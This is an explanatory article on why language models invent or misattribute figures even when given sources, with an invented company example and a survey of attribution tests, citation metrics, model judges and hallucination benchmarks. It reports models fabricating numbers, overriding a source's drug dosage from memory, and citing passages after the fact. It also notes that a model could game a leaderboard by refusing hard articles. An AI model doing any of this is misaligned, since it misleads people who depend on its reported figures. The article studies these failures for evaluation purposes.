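# Why Language Models Still Invent Numbers When Given Sources

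## What grounding is and how a figure can fail to be supported

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, and what it absorbs (its memory) lets it answer many questions without consulting a document. This memory has limits that matter to anyone who needs figures. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) name three in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*: models often get facts wrong, their training data should not contain private material such as a company's internal papers, and their memory cannot include anything that happened after training.

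The common remedy is grounding, which means giving the model documents, tables or passages, called sources, and having it write from them. Grounding ties an answer to material that a reader can look up. The model can still state figures that the sources don't support, and these are hard to spot because they appear among correct figures in the same confident prose.

A figure is supported if the source states it, or if it follows from the source by rounding, conversion or arithmetic, for the same thing, period and unit. Any other figure that the text presents as based on its sources is unsupported.

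### A made-up example

Take an invented company, with invented numbers. A model receives this passage as its source:

> In 2025 the company's revenue was $412 million, up from $380 million in 2024. Its European division took $96 million in 2025. The company closed two of its 15 plants. Managers said margins improved.

The model then writes a summary that makes five claims:

1. Revenue was $412 million.
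2. It grew 8.4%.
3. Europe took $96 million in 2024.
4. 13 plants remain.
5. Operating margin rose to 11.3%.

Claim 1 repeats a figure printed in the source. Claims 2 and 4 give derived figures, which the source doesn't print but which can be calculated from it (412 divided by 380 is 1.084, and 15 minus 2 is 13). All three claims are supported. Claim 3 gives a misattributed figure, since the $96 million is in the source but belongs to 2025. Claim 5 gives a fabricated figure, which has no basis in the passage. A figure can also be miscalculated. If the summary had put growth at 7.8%, the likely error would be dividing the $32 million rise by 2025 revenue instead of 2024 revenue.

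Claim 5 deserves the closest look because it has some basis in the source, which makes a vague remark about margins. The summary turns that remark into a specific measure, operating margin, with a value precise to a tenth of a point. The result fits an account of rising sales and closed plants, and a hurried reader who checks only whether the source mentions margins would miss the problem. Training tends to favour a claim like this over admitting that the information is missing. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a similar problem in practice, where experts caught a system for answering scholarly questions inventing performance metrics and percentage differences that its source documents did not support.

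### How a model writes a figure

Jurafsky and Martin describe how a language model generates text. Software joins the instructions, the user's question and any documents into one string and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the sequence through a neural network, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In their example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The program picks one token, often the most likely, though a setting called temperature can let it pick less likely ones. It adds that token to the string and runs the network again, repeating until the model generates a token that marks the end.

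A source enters this loop only as part of the string. It changes the context, and therefore the probabilities, but not the model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its memory. With the company passage in place, "412" becomes a very likely continuation of "In 2025 revenue was $". But 380 and 96 are also in the context, and the model's memory of what revenue figures look like affects the probabilities too. No step in the loop finds the right cell and copies it, so when a figure is correct, it is because the probabilities favoured the right digits.

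The same loop can produce claim 5. Suppose the model has already written "Operating margin rose to". A percentage usually follows those words, so the problem starts before any digit appears: a number is now the probable next token whether or not the context holds a suitable one. Each token joins the context for the next, so after an "11" a decimal point and another digit are likely, and the finished figure looks just like a copied one.

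Numbers are hard for language models to handle. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the Qwen models and early Llama models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Some models therefore generate "412" in three steps and others in one. In both cases, the standard training penalty does not weigh a wrong digit by its effect on the value, as Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MoMaTune*. For example, it does not reflect that writing $512 million for $412 million is an error 100 times larger than writing $413 million. In a small model they tested on physics measurements, changing the first decimal of a value moved the model's internal representation only about twice as far as changing the fourth, although the first change was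 1,000 times larger. Further training on numerical records raised the ratio to about 18, so training can at least partly correct the weakness.

Training can also bias which digits a model writes. In everyday data, small leading digits are more common than large ones (Benford's law), and Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found the same skew in a large training corpus. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose answers used all ten digits equally often. The models overproduced small digits, and in the model they show in detail, the skew was even stronger at the first wrong digit of a wrong answer. In one case, a Llama model had to double the last number in a list ending 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, and treated 1.81 as the last number. These were small models doing arithmetic, so the result is little evidence of how often a current model would misread an annual report. It does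 show that training can influence which digit a model writes even when the right one is in the prompt.

Direct tests show that models aren't guaranteed to copy numbers correctly. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open-weight models (which anyone can download) to copy lists of 28-digit decimals into a program. With 100 numbers, 909 of 2,200 runs were perfect, and the best model made no mistakes in any of its runs. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was perfect. Part of the reason is that small error rates compound. If each token has a small chance ε of being wrong, a sequence of T tokens has no errors with probability of roughly (1 − ε)^T. At one error per thousand tokens, that is about 90% for 100 tokens and 5% for 3,000. However, many of the failed runs left numbers out or lost track of the list entirely,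 so the experiment is weaker evidence that models alter digits.

Stronger models also have this problem. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro reproduce strings of two symbols and convert lists of 200 to 500 data points into another format. All three failed on a substantial fraction of inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones. Wen and colleagues propose that a model partly finds its place by matching the last few tokens against a similar stretch of the input and continuing from there. If the input contains several similar stretches, the model may continue from the wrong one. They deliberately chose repetitive data. They did not test financial tables, but a table whose rows share their wording and differ in one number is somewhat similar.

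Reproducing five short figures from a four-sentence passage is far easier than any of this. In a summary of that size, wrong digits are probably a smaller risk than attaching a figure to the wrong year or supplying one where the source has none.

### From a pile of documents to a cited answer

The company passage fits into a prompt, but a company's whole archive may not. If it doesn't, a search step has to select what goes into the prompt. Grounding that uses such a step is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, an engineering post from September 2024, advised developers to skip the search and include everything if the collection was smaller than 200,000 tokens, about 500 pages. For larger collections, a typical system splits the documents into pieces, searches them, and inserts the best ones into the prompt. The model then writes an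 answer with citations, and each of these steps can introduce a different kind of error into a figure.

**Splitting.** The system splits documents into passages, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens. A split can separate a number from the words that give it meaning. Anthropic gives the example "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which doesn't identify the company or the quarter on its own. If a split removed "in 2025" from the sentence about the European division, the model would have $96 million without a year and could easily guess claim 3.

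To find relevant passages, the system converts each passage and the question into vectors (lists of numbers that encode meaning) and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Many systems add a keyword search, and a second model may rerank the results. In Anthropic's tests, 5.7% of the relevant passages were missing from the top 20. Adding a line of context to each passage and using keyword search and reranking cut that to 1.9%. When the search misses the passage that contains the answer, the model has no source for it. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system like those businesses use and collected its mistakes. They asked it about large-scale financing at two companies, and the search returned passages on only one. The answer presented a $200 million acquisition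 as a financing activity, but the correct figure for that company was $100 million of capital raised.

Inserting more passages raises the chance of including the right one, but it also adds numbers unrelated to the question. In their *SoK* survey, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) note that models often overlook material in the middle of a long input. When Leung and colleagues asked for the year of a corporate governance report, the passages discussed events from several years. The system suggested that the report covered 2018 and 2021, but the correct answer was 2018.

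A model that has its passages can still go wrong when writing the answer. The same system added two numbers that did not belong together and reported that a company had cut its liabilities by $50 million, when the correct figure was $30 million. In another case, the documents did not give a company's total liabilities at all. The model started from $150 million, subtracted an acquisition, some financing and an investment, added a restructuring charge and arrived at $85 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the method came from the model's memory of how finance works, and the documents do not support the total.

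**Citing.** Where the model writes its own citations, they come out of the same loop as everything else, so a sound reference can stand beside an unsound number. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, gives the example of a model that puts Philippine growth in 2024 at 6% when the official World Bank figure is 5.7%. A link to the right dataset would make the error look more reliable. (Citation recall and citation precision, two scores for this step, measure how fully statements have the backing of their citations and how many citations do any backing.)

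Some newer systems search in a loop, in which the model reads, decides what else it needs, and searches again. Deep research systems, which search the web and write long cited reports, work this way. In Mishra and colleagues' formal description, the system adds each intermediate conclusion to its working memory alongside the retrieved text. An unsupported figure from an early round can therefore be in the context of a later one, and the loop itself does not distinguish it from a figure in a source.

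How much each step contributes is uncertain. Leung and colleagues ran an automatic classifier over 832 wrong answers, and it attributed 30% to splitting, 32% to search, 7% to reranking and 33% to writing. These shares are rough, because the classifier agreed with human judges on the step in only 58% of cases, and the humans blamed search more often. A before-and-after comparison is more informative. When the team changed how the system split documents and passed more passages to the model, wrong answers fell to 534, but the number the classifier attributed to writing changed little, from 272 to 288. *TaSR-RAG* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In a sample of failures where the search had found the needed evidence, 64.5% arose after retrieval and reranking. Both counts include wrong answers without figures, but they suggest that better search reduces search errors and has little effect on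 how often the model misuses good passages.

### Supported and true

Jurafsky and Martin define a hallucination, the usual word for a model's inventions, as a response that is not faithful to the facts of the world. This definition concerns whether a response is true, which is different from whether its sources support it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) distinguishes factual errors, such as an incorrect date, from faithfulness errors, where a text adds facts or interpretations that its input does not support.

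A figure can pass one test and fail the other. If someone at the made-up company mistyped the report and revenue was really $421 million, Claim 1 would be false, but the source would still support it. If the operating margin really did reach 11.3% and the model had learned that from other text in training, Claim 5 would be true, but a reader couldn't confirm it from the source, which gives no margin.

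The second case matters because a model's memory sometimes overrides a source. Solatorio recounts an experiment in which researchers gave a model an altered drug dosage and the model sometimes "corrected" it to another value. The replacement may have been closer to normal medical practice, but it misreported the source. A pharmacist checking what a doctor had ordered would need the number on the page, even if it looked odd.

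Whether a source supports a figure is a narrower question than whether the figure is true, and it is much easier to check because the check requires only the figure and the source. Solatorio's scheme marks a number as verified when it matches a record in a database, but this does not establish that the record is true. Whoever chooses the sources is responsible for their accuracy.

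## How to decide whether a source supports a figure

Two careful readers can disagree about whether a source supports a figure unless they apply the same test. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement passes if an ordinary reader, with a chosen level of confidence, would accept the sentence "According to the source, ..." with the statement filled in. A statement can pass even if the source is wrong, but not if any of its details are unsupported.

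### The procedure

For a figure, the test breaks down into five steps.

1. Rewrite the claim so that it stands alone. "It grew 8.4%" could be about anything. If the made-up company summary has the title "2025 results", the full claim is "The company's revenue grew 8.4% from 2024 to 2025". The missing words have to come from the text around the claim. A checker who takes them from the source may repair a vague claim without noticing, so Rashkin and colleagues hid the source until annotators had decided whether they understood the statement. Some statements fail at this point. One model wrote "On 18 July 2016, 8,777 were suspended", and a reader can't tell what the 8,777 were.

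2. Find the passage. It is better to look for the company and the measure than for the number, because a derived figure doesn't appear in the source at all and a printed one may be in another unit. If the claim has a citation, the checker should start there. Sometimes the support turns out to be in a different document. The figure is then supported but its citation is wrong, and these are separate verdicts.

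3. Match the entity, measure, period, unit and scope. Claim 3 fails on the period. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a model credited the baseball player Manny Trillo with 1,780 hits and 1,562 stolen bases, but in the table 1,780 is the number of games and 1,562 the number of hits. Another caption gave a Costa Rican candidate 11 "seats" in San José. The table doesn't label its numbers, so the unit had no support. Scope is easy to miss. "13 plants remain" means 13 of the original 15, while "the company has 13 plants" also assumes that it opened no new ones.

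4. Allow for rounding, conversion and arithmetic, and write the calculation out. 412 divided by 380 is 1.0842, so "8.4%" and "about 8%" both follow from the passage. "8.42%" looks more exact than the source allows: if the company rounded both revenues to the nearest million, growth could be anywhere from 8.1% to 8.7%. A currency conversion needs an exchange rate, and if the source doesn't give one, the rate needs a source of its own. Sums can also hide assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical versions.

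5. Reach a verdict. The figure is supported if every element matches and the calculation works. If anything fails, it is unsupported, and a note of what failed will separate a misattributed figure such as claim 3 from a fabricated one such as claim 5. For close calls, the guidelines that Rashkin and colleagues gave their annotators suggest imagining that you wrote the source and asking whether you would accept the claim as an accurate account of it.

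### Why searching for the number fails

Searching the source for each number in a claim gives the right verdict for only two of the five claims in the company example. This search matches only complete numbers, so "12" does not match "412".

| Claim | Verdict from the procedure | Number search |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revenue was $412 million | Supported | Passes (right) |
| 2. It grew 8.4% | Supported, 412 ÷ 380 = 1.084 | Rejects (wrong) |
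| 3. Europe took $96 million in 2024 | Unsupported, the figure is for 2025 | Passes (wrong) |
| 4. 13 plants remain | Supported, 15 − 2 = 13 | Rejects (wrong) |
| 5. Operating margin rose to 11.3% | Unsupported, no value in the source | Rejects (right) |

Claim 3 passes because 96 and 2024 are both in the passage, although they don't belong together. The search accepts some unsupported figures and rejects some supported ones, so making it stricter or looser would only reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other. It can still help sort claims. If a number is missing from the source, it is either derived or unsupported, and the checker should look for a calculation that produces it. If the number is present, the checker still has to match it to the right entity and period.

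### Claims without digits

"Revenue increased" is also a quantitative claim, but a number search can't test it. The checker has to turn it into a comparison between revenue in 2025 and in 2024, then follow the same steps. The passage supports the claim because $412 million is more than $380 million. It also supports "most revenue came from outside Europe", because subtracting Europe's $96 million from $412 million leaves $316 million, or 77% of the total. It does not support "European revenue increased", because it gives no European figure for 2024.

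"Margins improved" is harder to judge. The passage attributes this claim to managers, and a summary that drops the attribution presents a company's opinion of itself as fact. A strict checker would require the summary to include "managers said".

Rankings need extra care because they depend on the figure for every item that could be ranked. The guidelines from Rashkin and colleagues include a caption that ranks Albanians as the largest ethnic group in Gjilan, a municipality in Kosovo, "followed by Serbs with 624 and Roma with 361 persons". The guidelines rate the caption as fully supported. The table clearly supports the first part, since it counts 87,814 Albanians among 90,178 residents. The second part is doubtful because the text above the table, which also puts Serbs second, mentions 978 Turks, more than the 624 Serbs.

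### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers score a whole text by combining the verdicts on its individual claims. Two widely used scores come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. For a statement s that cites a set of sources C, let φ(C, s) be 1 if those sources, read together, support the whole statement, and 0 if they don't.

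- The citation recall of s is 1 if C contains at least one source and φ(C, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. The score for the text is the average over its statements.
- The citation precision of a single citation c is 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0. The score for the text is the average over its citations.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In words, c can't support the statement alone, and the other citations support it without c.

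To apply this to the company example, we can treat the passage's four sentences as separate sources: A (revenue), B (Europe), C (plants) and D (margins). Claims 1 and 2 cite A, claim 3 cites B, claim 4 cites C and claim 5 cites D. We then add a superfluous citation of C to claim 1.

Claims 1, 2 and 4 have full support, so citation recall is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Citation precision is 3 out of 6, or 50%. The extra citation is irrelevant because the sentence about plants doesn't support the revenue figure and A supports it alone. The citations on claims 3 and 5 score 0 because those claims have a recall of 0. Without the extra citation, precision would be 60%.

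The rule for irrelevance needs both conditions because some figures depend on two sources. If one document gave the revenue for 2025 and another gave it for 2024, neither alone would support the 8.4% growth figure. Removing either would leave the figure unsupported, so the rule correctly keeps both.

The rule works less well with partial support. Suppose claim 2 cites an annual report, which gives both revenues, and a press release, which gives only the 2025 revenue. The press release supports half the calculation, but the rule counts it as irrelevant because the report is sufficient on its own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. Other benchmarks define precision differently. For example, ScholarQA-CS2, which *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) examines, counts a citation toward precision if it supports the claim fully or partially, but its recall still requires full support.

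A precision score is hard to interpret without its definition, because the choice of definition can matter more than the choice of model. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same systems with ALCE's measures and with a revised version of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision was 40% with ALCE's measures and 72% with the revised ones, while its recall barely changed, from 24% to 26%.

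An answer can also score high on both recall and precision without being useful. Gao and colleagues tested a fake system that copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited it. The system scored 98.7% on both measures, but its answers contained less than half as many of the correct facts as ChatGPT's.

### How a loose judging prompt raises the score

Gao and colleagues used a small classifier for φ. Many newer evaluations use a model judge, a language model that receives the claim, the source and instructions for rating whether the source supports the claim. Its rating depends on the wording of the instructions.

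Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used such a judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* to reward good citations while training a research agent. In their precision prompt, they tell the judge to rate a source as relevant if it supports some key points of the statement. In their recall prompt, they allow a rating of "fully supported" if the source supports most of the information.

Requiring a source to support most of a claim is a poor standard for figures. A judge could reasonably decide that Claim 3 meets it, because the company, region, measure and amount are right and only the year is wrong. Claim 5 would pass a test of relevance, since its cited source is about margins improving.

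A prompt that required only relevance would therefore pass all five claims, and recall would rise from 60% to 100% even though the summary was no better. Precision would rise from 50% to 83%, because only the superfluous citation about plants would fail. The example is made up, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its usual size. A stricter prompt would require support for every detail, list the elements to match, and have the judge quote the passage and write out any calculation before giving a verdict.

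### Citations that support a figure from memory

A cited source can support a figure that the model did not take from it. Suppose the model had learned in training that the company's revenue was $412 million. It could write the figure from memory and then cite the passage because the two match. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such a citation correct but unfaithful. It defines a citation as faithful if the document was in the model's context, supports the statement, and causally affected what the model wrote.

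The researchers tested this on Command R+, which Cohere trained to write from sources. The model answered questions from retrieved passages and cited them. The researchers then copied a few words from each answer into a different passage and ran the model again. The copied words added no real evidence and so gave no good reason to cite the altered passage. The model still cited it in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

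Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added the missing control, a run without the copied words. The control shows that raw rates for already-cited passages are misleading, because the model would often have cited those passages anyway. For relevant but uncited passages, the copied words moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

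Khan and Bhuyan raise a more charitable explanation. The altered passage does contain the words, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites that one. Both studies also used fairly small or old models and general questions, so the rates may not apply to figures or to current systems.

Faithfulness doesn't affect the verdict on a single figure. Claim 1 is supported however the model arrived at it. But faithfulness matters to anyone who plans to use the same system again, because a model that relies on memory is right only while its memory matches the source. One of the conditions that Wallat and colleagues set out suggests a simple check, which is to change $412 million to $437 million in a copy of the passage and run the model again. If the model still writes $412 million, it is probably not using the passage.

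### How far to trust human and model judges

Trained people usually agree on whether a source supports a statement. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, five annotators judged each item, and pairs of them agreed in 88% to 92% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.69 to 0.79. The annotators' agreement with two of the researchers was lower, at 0.54 to 0.61. Most of the disagreements involved vague wording, and the researchers tended to be stricter.

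Several studies from 2026 compare model judges with people:

- Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, had people and a method based on GPT-5 mini sort 50 sentences from a deep research system by type of citation error.
- *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compares verdicts on 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations.
- *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) checks a model judge against a legal expert on citations in Chinese legal reports.
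- *EJAI* (2026) covers 185 claims from a civic AI tool for questions about data centres.

The table gives raw agreement where available, and kappa (κ), another measure that corrects for chance.

| Study | Humans with each other | Model with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Hirsch and colleagues | κ 0.71 | 76%, κ 0.62 |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | 91%, κ 0.85 | 89–91%, κ 0.81–0.86 |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | – | κ 0.82 |
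| *EJAI* | κ 0.34 | 86–90%, κ 0.25–0.29 (two humans and a model together) |

The last row has high raw agreement but very low kappa, which can happen when raters give nearly all claims the same label. Kappa is (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each approve 93% of claims and agree on 90%. They would agree on 0.93² + 0.07², or about 87%, by chance, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. If each had approved half the claims, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because nearly all the labels in its samples are the same.

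The low kappa is still meaningful. In the same example, a judge that approved every claim without reading it would agree with either rater 93% of the time, more often than the raters agree with each other. Raw agreement can therefore be high even if the judge misses every unsupported figure. The share of unsupported claims that the judge catches is a more useful measure. The classifier that Gao and colleagues used caught 82% of the statements that people found insufficiently supported, and 84% of its warnings were correct. Their questions did not involve mathematical reasoning, so the classifier may do worse on derived figures.

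The clinical study is more encouraging. The model judge rated 30 pairs as fully supported, and both annotators agreed on all 30. Whenever the judge and an annotator disagreed, the judge was stricter. But with only 30 approvals, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as about 10%.

Other judges are too generous. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of Brazilian regulatory documents, models rated search results more favourably than people did. The models also agreed with each other (κ 0.63 to 0.91) more than with people (mostly 0.41 to 0.60). They were judging relevance rather than support, but this pattern is a reason not to treat a second model's agreement as confirmation. Agreement with experts also varies widely by task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies of model judges in medicine, in which it ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

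Anyone who relies on a model judge, or on an automatic verifier built around one, should therefore test it on their own material. A random sample may contain too few unsupported figures to measure how many the judge misses. It helps to add some, for example by changing a year, swapping two rows of a table or inventing a margin, and then count how many the judge catches.

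## How to measure the rate of unsupported figures

Each verdict applies to a single figure. To turn verdicts into an error rate, a tester has to decide what to count, and that choice can change the result more than switching models would. The summary of the made-up company contains five figures, two of which the source doesn't support, so the error rate per figure is 40%. The rate per summary is 100%, because the only summary contains an error. A tester who wants to know how often the model invents a value that its source lacks would look only at the operating margin and would also get 100%, one out of one.

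Published tests use all three denominators, often under the same name, "hallucination rate". The same model can therefore score 3% on one test and 30% on another without behaving any differently.

### Trap questions

A trap question is one whose answer the tester knows is absent from the sources. "What was the company's operating margin in 2025?" is a trap question for the company passage. The only acceptable response is to abstain, so a program can score the response without judging what a source supports.

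The hard part is being sure that an answer is absent, since a long archive may mention it somewhere unexpected. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoided this problem by generating documents from a database of invented entities and facts, using templates rather than a language model to write the text. Because the database held every fact in the documents, Roig knew which questions had answers and what those answers were.

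The questions had twelve levels. Four required a fact from one document, six required counting, adding or comparing across several documents, and two were traps. Questions in one trap level were about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, and those in the other were about fields that a particular document leaves out. Roig tested 35 open-weight models, with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters, on sets of documents totalling 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens (about 80, 320 and 500 pages at Anthropic's ratio). Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, and the experiment used 172 billion tokens in all.

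At 32,000 tokens, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated an answer to 1.19% of the traps. Seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%, and the median model fabricated about a quarter of the time. These rates are best cases because Roig used the temperature at which each model fabricated least. The table shows how some of the rates changed with longer documents.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
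|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | – |

No model kept its fabrication rate below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but this looks worse than it is. Only 11 models ran at that length, and that group excluded five of the seven that had stayed below 10% on the shortest documents. A fairer comparison uses the same 11 models at both lengths. All 11 fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, and their median rate rose from 23% to 41%. Length does matter, but its effect varies by model. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next started at about the same rate and ended almost 60 points apart.

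A model can be good at finding facts and still invent them. At the temperature where it was most accurate overall, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but fabricated answers to 53% of the unanswerable trap questions. GLM 4.5 Air found about as many facts (91%) but fabricated on only 3% of the traps. A test with only answerable questions would score the two models about the same. Model size was also a poor predictor of fabrication. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models, fabricated on 27% of the traps.

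Developers often set the temperature to zero for factual work. Roig argues against doing so automatically, partly because a higher setting gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. But three of his four settings were above zero, so one of those three would come out best about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference. Zero came out best in 47% of the combinations, nearly twice the 25% expected by chance. His stronger reason is that some models at temperature zero got stuck repeating themselves when given long documents. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.6% of its answers at temperature zero, compared with 0.05% at a temperature of 1.

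Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a vendor of AI software for businesses. The models he tested date from 2025 or earlier and are no longer the newest, and they include none of the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The traps cover missing entities and fields in general, so not every fabricated answer is a number. Small differences between models mean little, because the same Qwen model fabricated answers on 21.6% of the traps on one server and 24.0% on another with identical hardware.

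A trap rate applies only where the source has a gap. To estimate how many errors a real task will produce, we also need the share of requested figures that the source lacks (m) and the error rate on figures that it contains (e). If f is the trap rate, the expected share of unsupported figures is m × f + (1 − m) × e. Suppose a model has to fill in a form with 40 fields from a report that lacks the figures for four of them, and that f is 25% and e is 1%. On average, the model will fabricate one figure in the four gaps and make 0.36 errors in the other 36 fields, so most of the errors will come from a tenth of the form.

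In a free-form summary, the model can leave out the operating margin, so a trap rate probably overstates the risk for summaries. The rate is most informative for forms, templates and tables, where each empty cell works like a trap question.

Anyone can test for invented numbers with their own documents by deleting a row from a table and asking for the missing value. The tester also has to remove every other mention of that value and check that it can't be calculated from what remains. For example, if the table still gives total revenue and the revenue of every other region, a model can work out Europe's revenue by subtraction.

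### Summaries and long answers

Many people who give a model sources want a summary or a report, where the model decides which claims to make. The tester can't prepare an answer key in advance, so tests of summaries and reports depend on a judge.

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced one of the best-known benchmarks, FACTS Grounding, with 1,719 examples. Each example contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, such as summarising the outcomes of a medical study, and an instruction to use only that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version, which keeps the same prompts but changes the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge reads the whole response and fails it if even one claim lacks support. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

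The judges also fail responses that dodge the request. For example, if a user asks why revenue fell, a response that says only that the company "faced challenges in Q3" fails, even though the source supports it. Without this rule, a model could get a high score by being vague.

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest pass rate, at 74%. GPT-5 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 69%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and GPT-5.1 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate of about one response in four isn't directly comparable to GLM 4.5's 1.19%, because the two figures measure different things and a long answer gives a model many chances to fail. If a response contained 30 independent claims, a pass rate of 74% would correspond to an error rate of about 1% per claim, because 0.99 to the power of 30 is 0.74. If it contained 10 claims, the rate would be about 3%.

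The judges are the weak point. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses and published each judge's precision and recall, which readers can use to work out the underlying counts.

| | Responses passed | Caught, of the 68 that people failed | Failed, of the 252 that people passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 252 (79%) | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 245 (77%) | 33 | 42 |
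| GPT-5 | 205 (64%) | 46 | 69 |

The Gemini judge missed more than half of the bad responses, but it also failed enough good ones that its pass rate came within three points of the human one. A pass rate close to the human one therefore doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right. On this sample, the two judges' average pass rate was 70%, compared with 79% for people, so the leaderboard may be somewhat too harsh on the models overall.

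The original judges were much more lenient, so the lower scores on the second version aren't evidence that models have become worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the three original judges, caught only 10 of the 68 bad responses when given the first version's instructions. The top score was 83.6% when Google DeepMind launched the first version.

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard for summaries. It replaced its original test in late 2025 because the leading models had bunched together at the top. By then researchers had also produced public datasets such as RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. Those datasets helped establish this kind of testing, but their error rates are now mostly of historical interest because the models that wrote the answers are long out of date.

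In the new test, each model summarises about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sport to law. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara excludes articles that a model declines to summarise and separately reports the share that the model did summarise. Readers need both numbers, because a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the difficult articles.

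At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for long articles and for technical ones. The instructions may partly explain why a small model beat much stronger ones. They tell the model not to infer anything, and a stronger model may be more inclined to draw conclusions. They also discourage derived figures, so a summary that calculated the made-up company's 8.4% growth would break Vectara's rule, although the source supports the figure.

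Gemini 3 Pro thus failed on 31% of responses in one test and 13.6% in the other. Both tests count an invented margin and an exaggerated adjective equally, so neither number is a rate of unsupported figures. The FACTS prompt writers also avoided tasks that need mathematical reasoning, so that test hardly covers derived figures. These leaderboards are useful for choosing which models to try. To learn how often a model gets figures wrong, a tester would have to extract the figures from the answers and score them separately.

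### Questions with numerical answers

Another approach is to ask only for numbers and compare the answers with a key. Strich, Isgorur and colleagues did this in *T2-RAGBench*, using 7,318 financial documents that mix text and tables and 23,088 questions from three older datasets. Most of the original questions made sense only with the right document attached, so a model rewrote them to include details such as the company and the year. The test could then also cover the search for the right document.

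Without any documents, two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B, got about 5% of the answers right, so memory was little help. With the right document in the prompt, they got 73% and 74%. With documents found by the best search method tested, both got 41%. That method put the right document among its top three results only 49% of the time.

The test marks any answer that isn't a number as wrong, including an honest statement that the passages don't contain the figure, so the 59% is not the rate of unsupported figures. Such a statement is the right response when the search has missed the document. Faulty questions also contribute to the errors. Strich and colleagues reviewed 1,583 wrong answers from the runs with the right document and found that most came from arithmetic mistakes, parsing errors or unnecessary reasoning, but about 11% came from badly worded questions.

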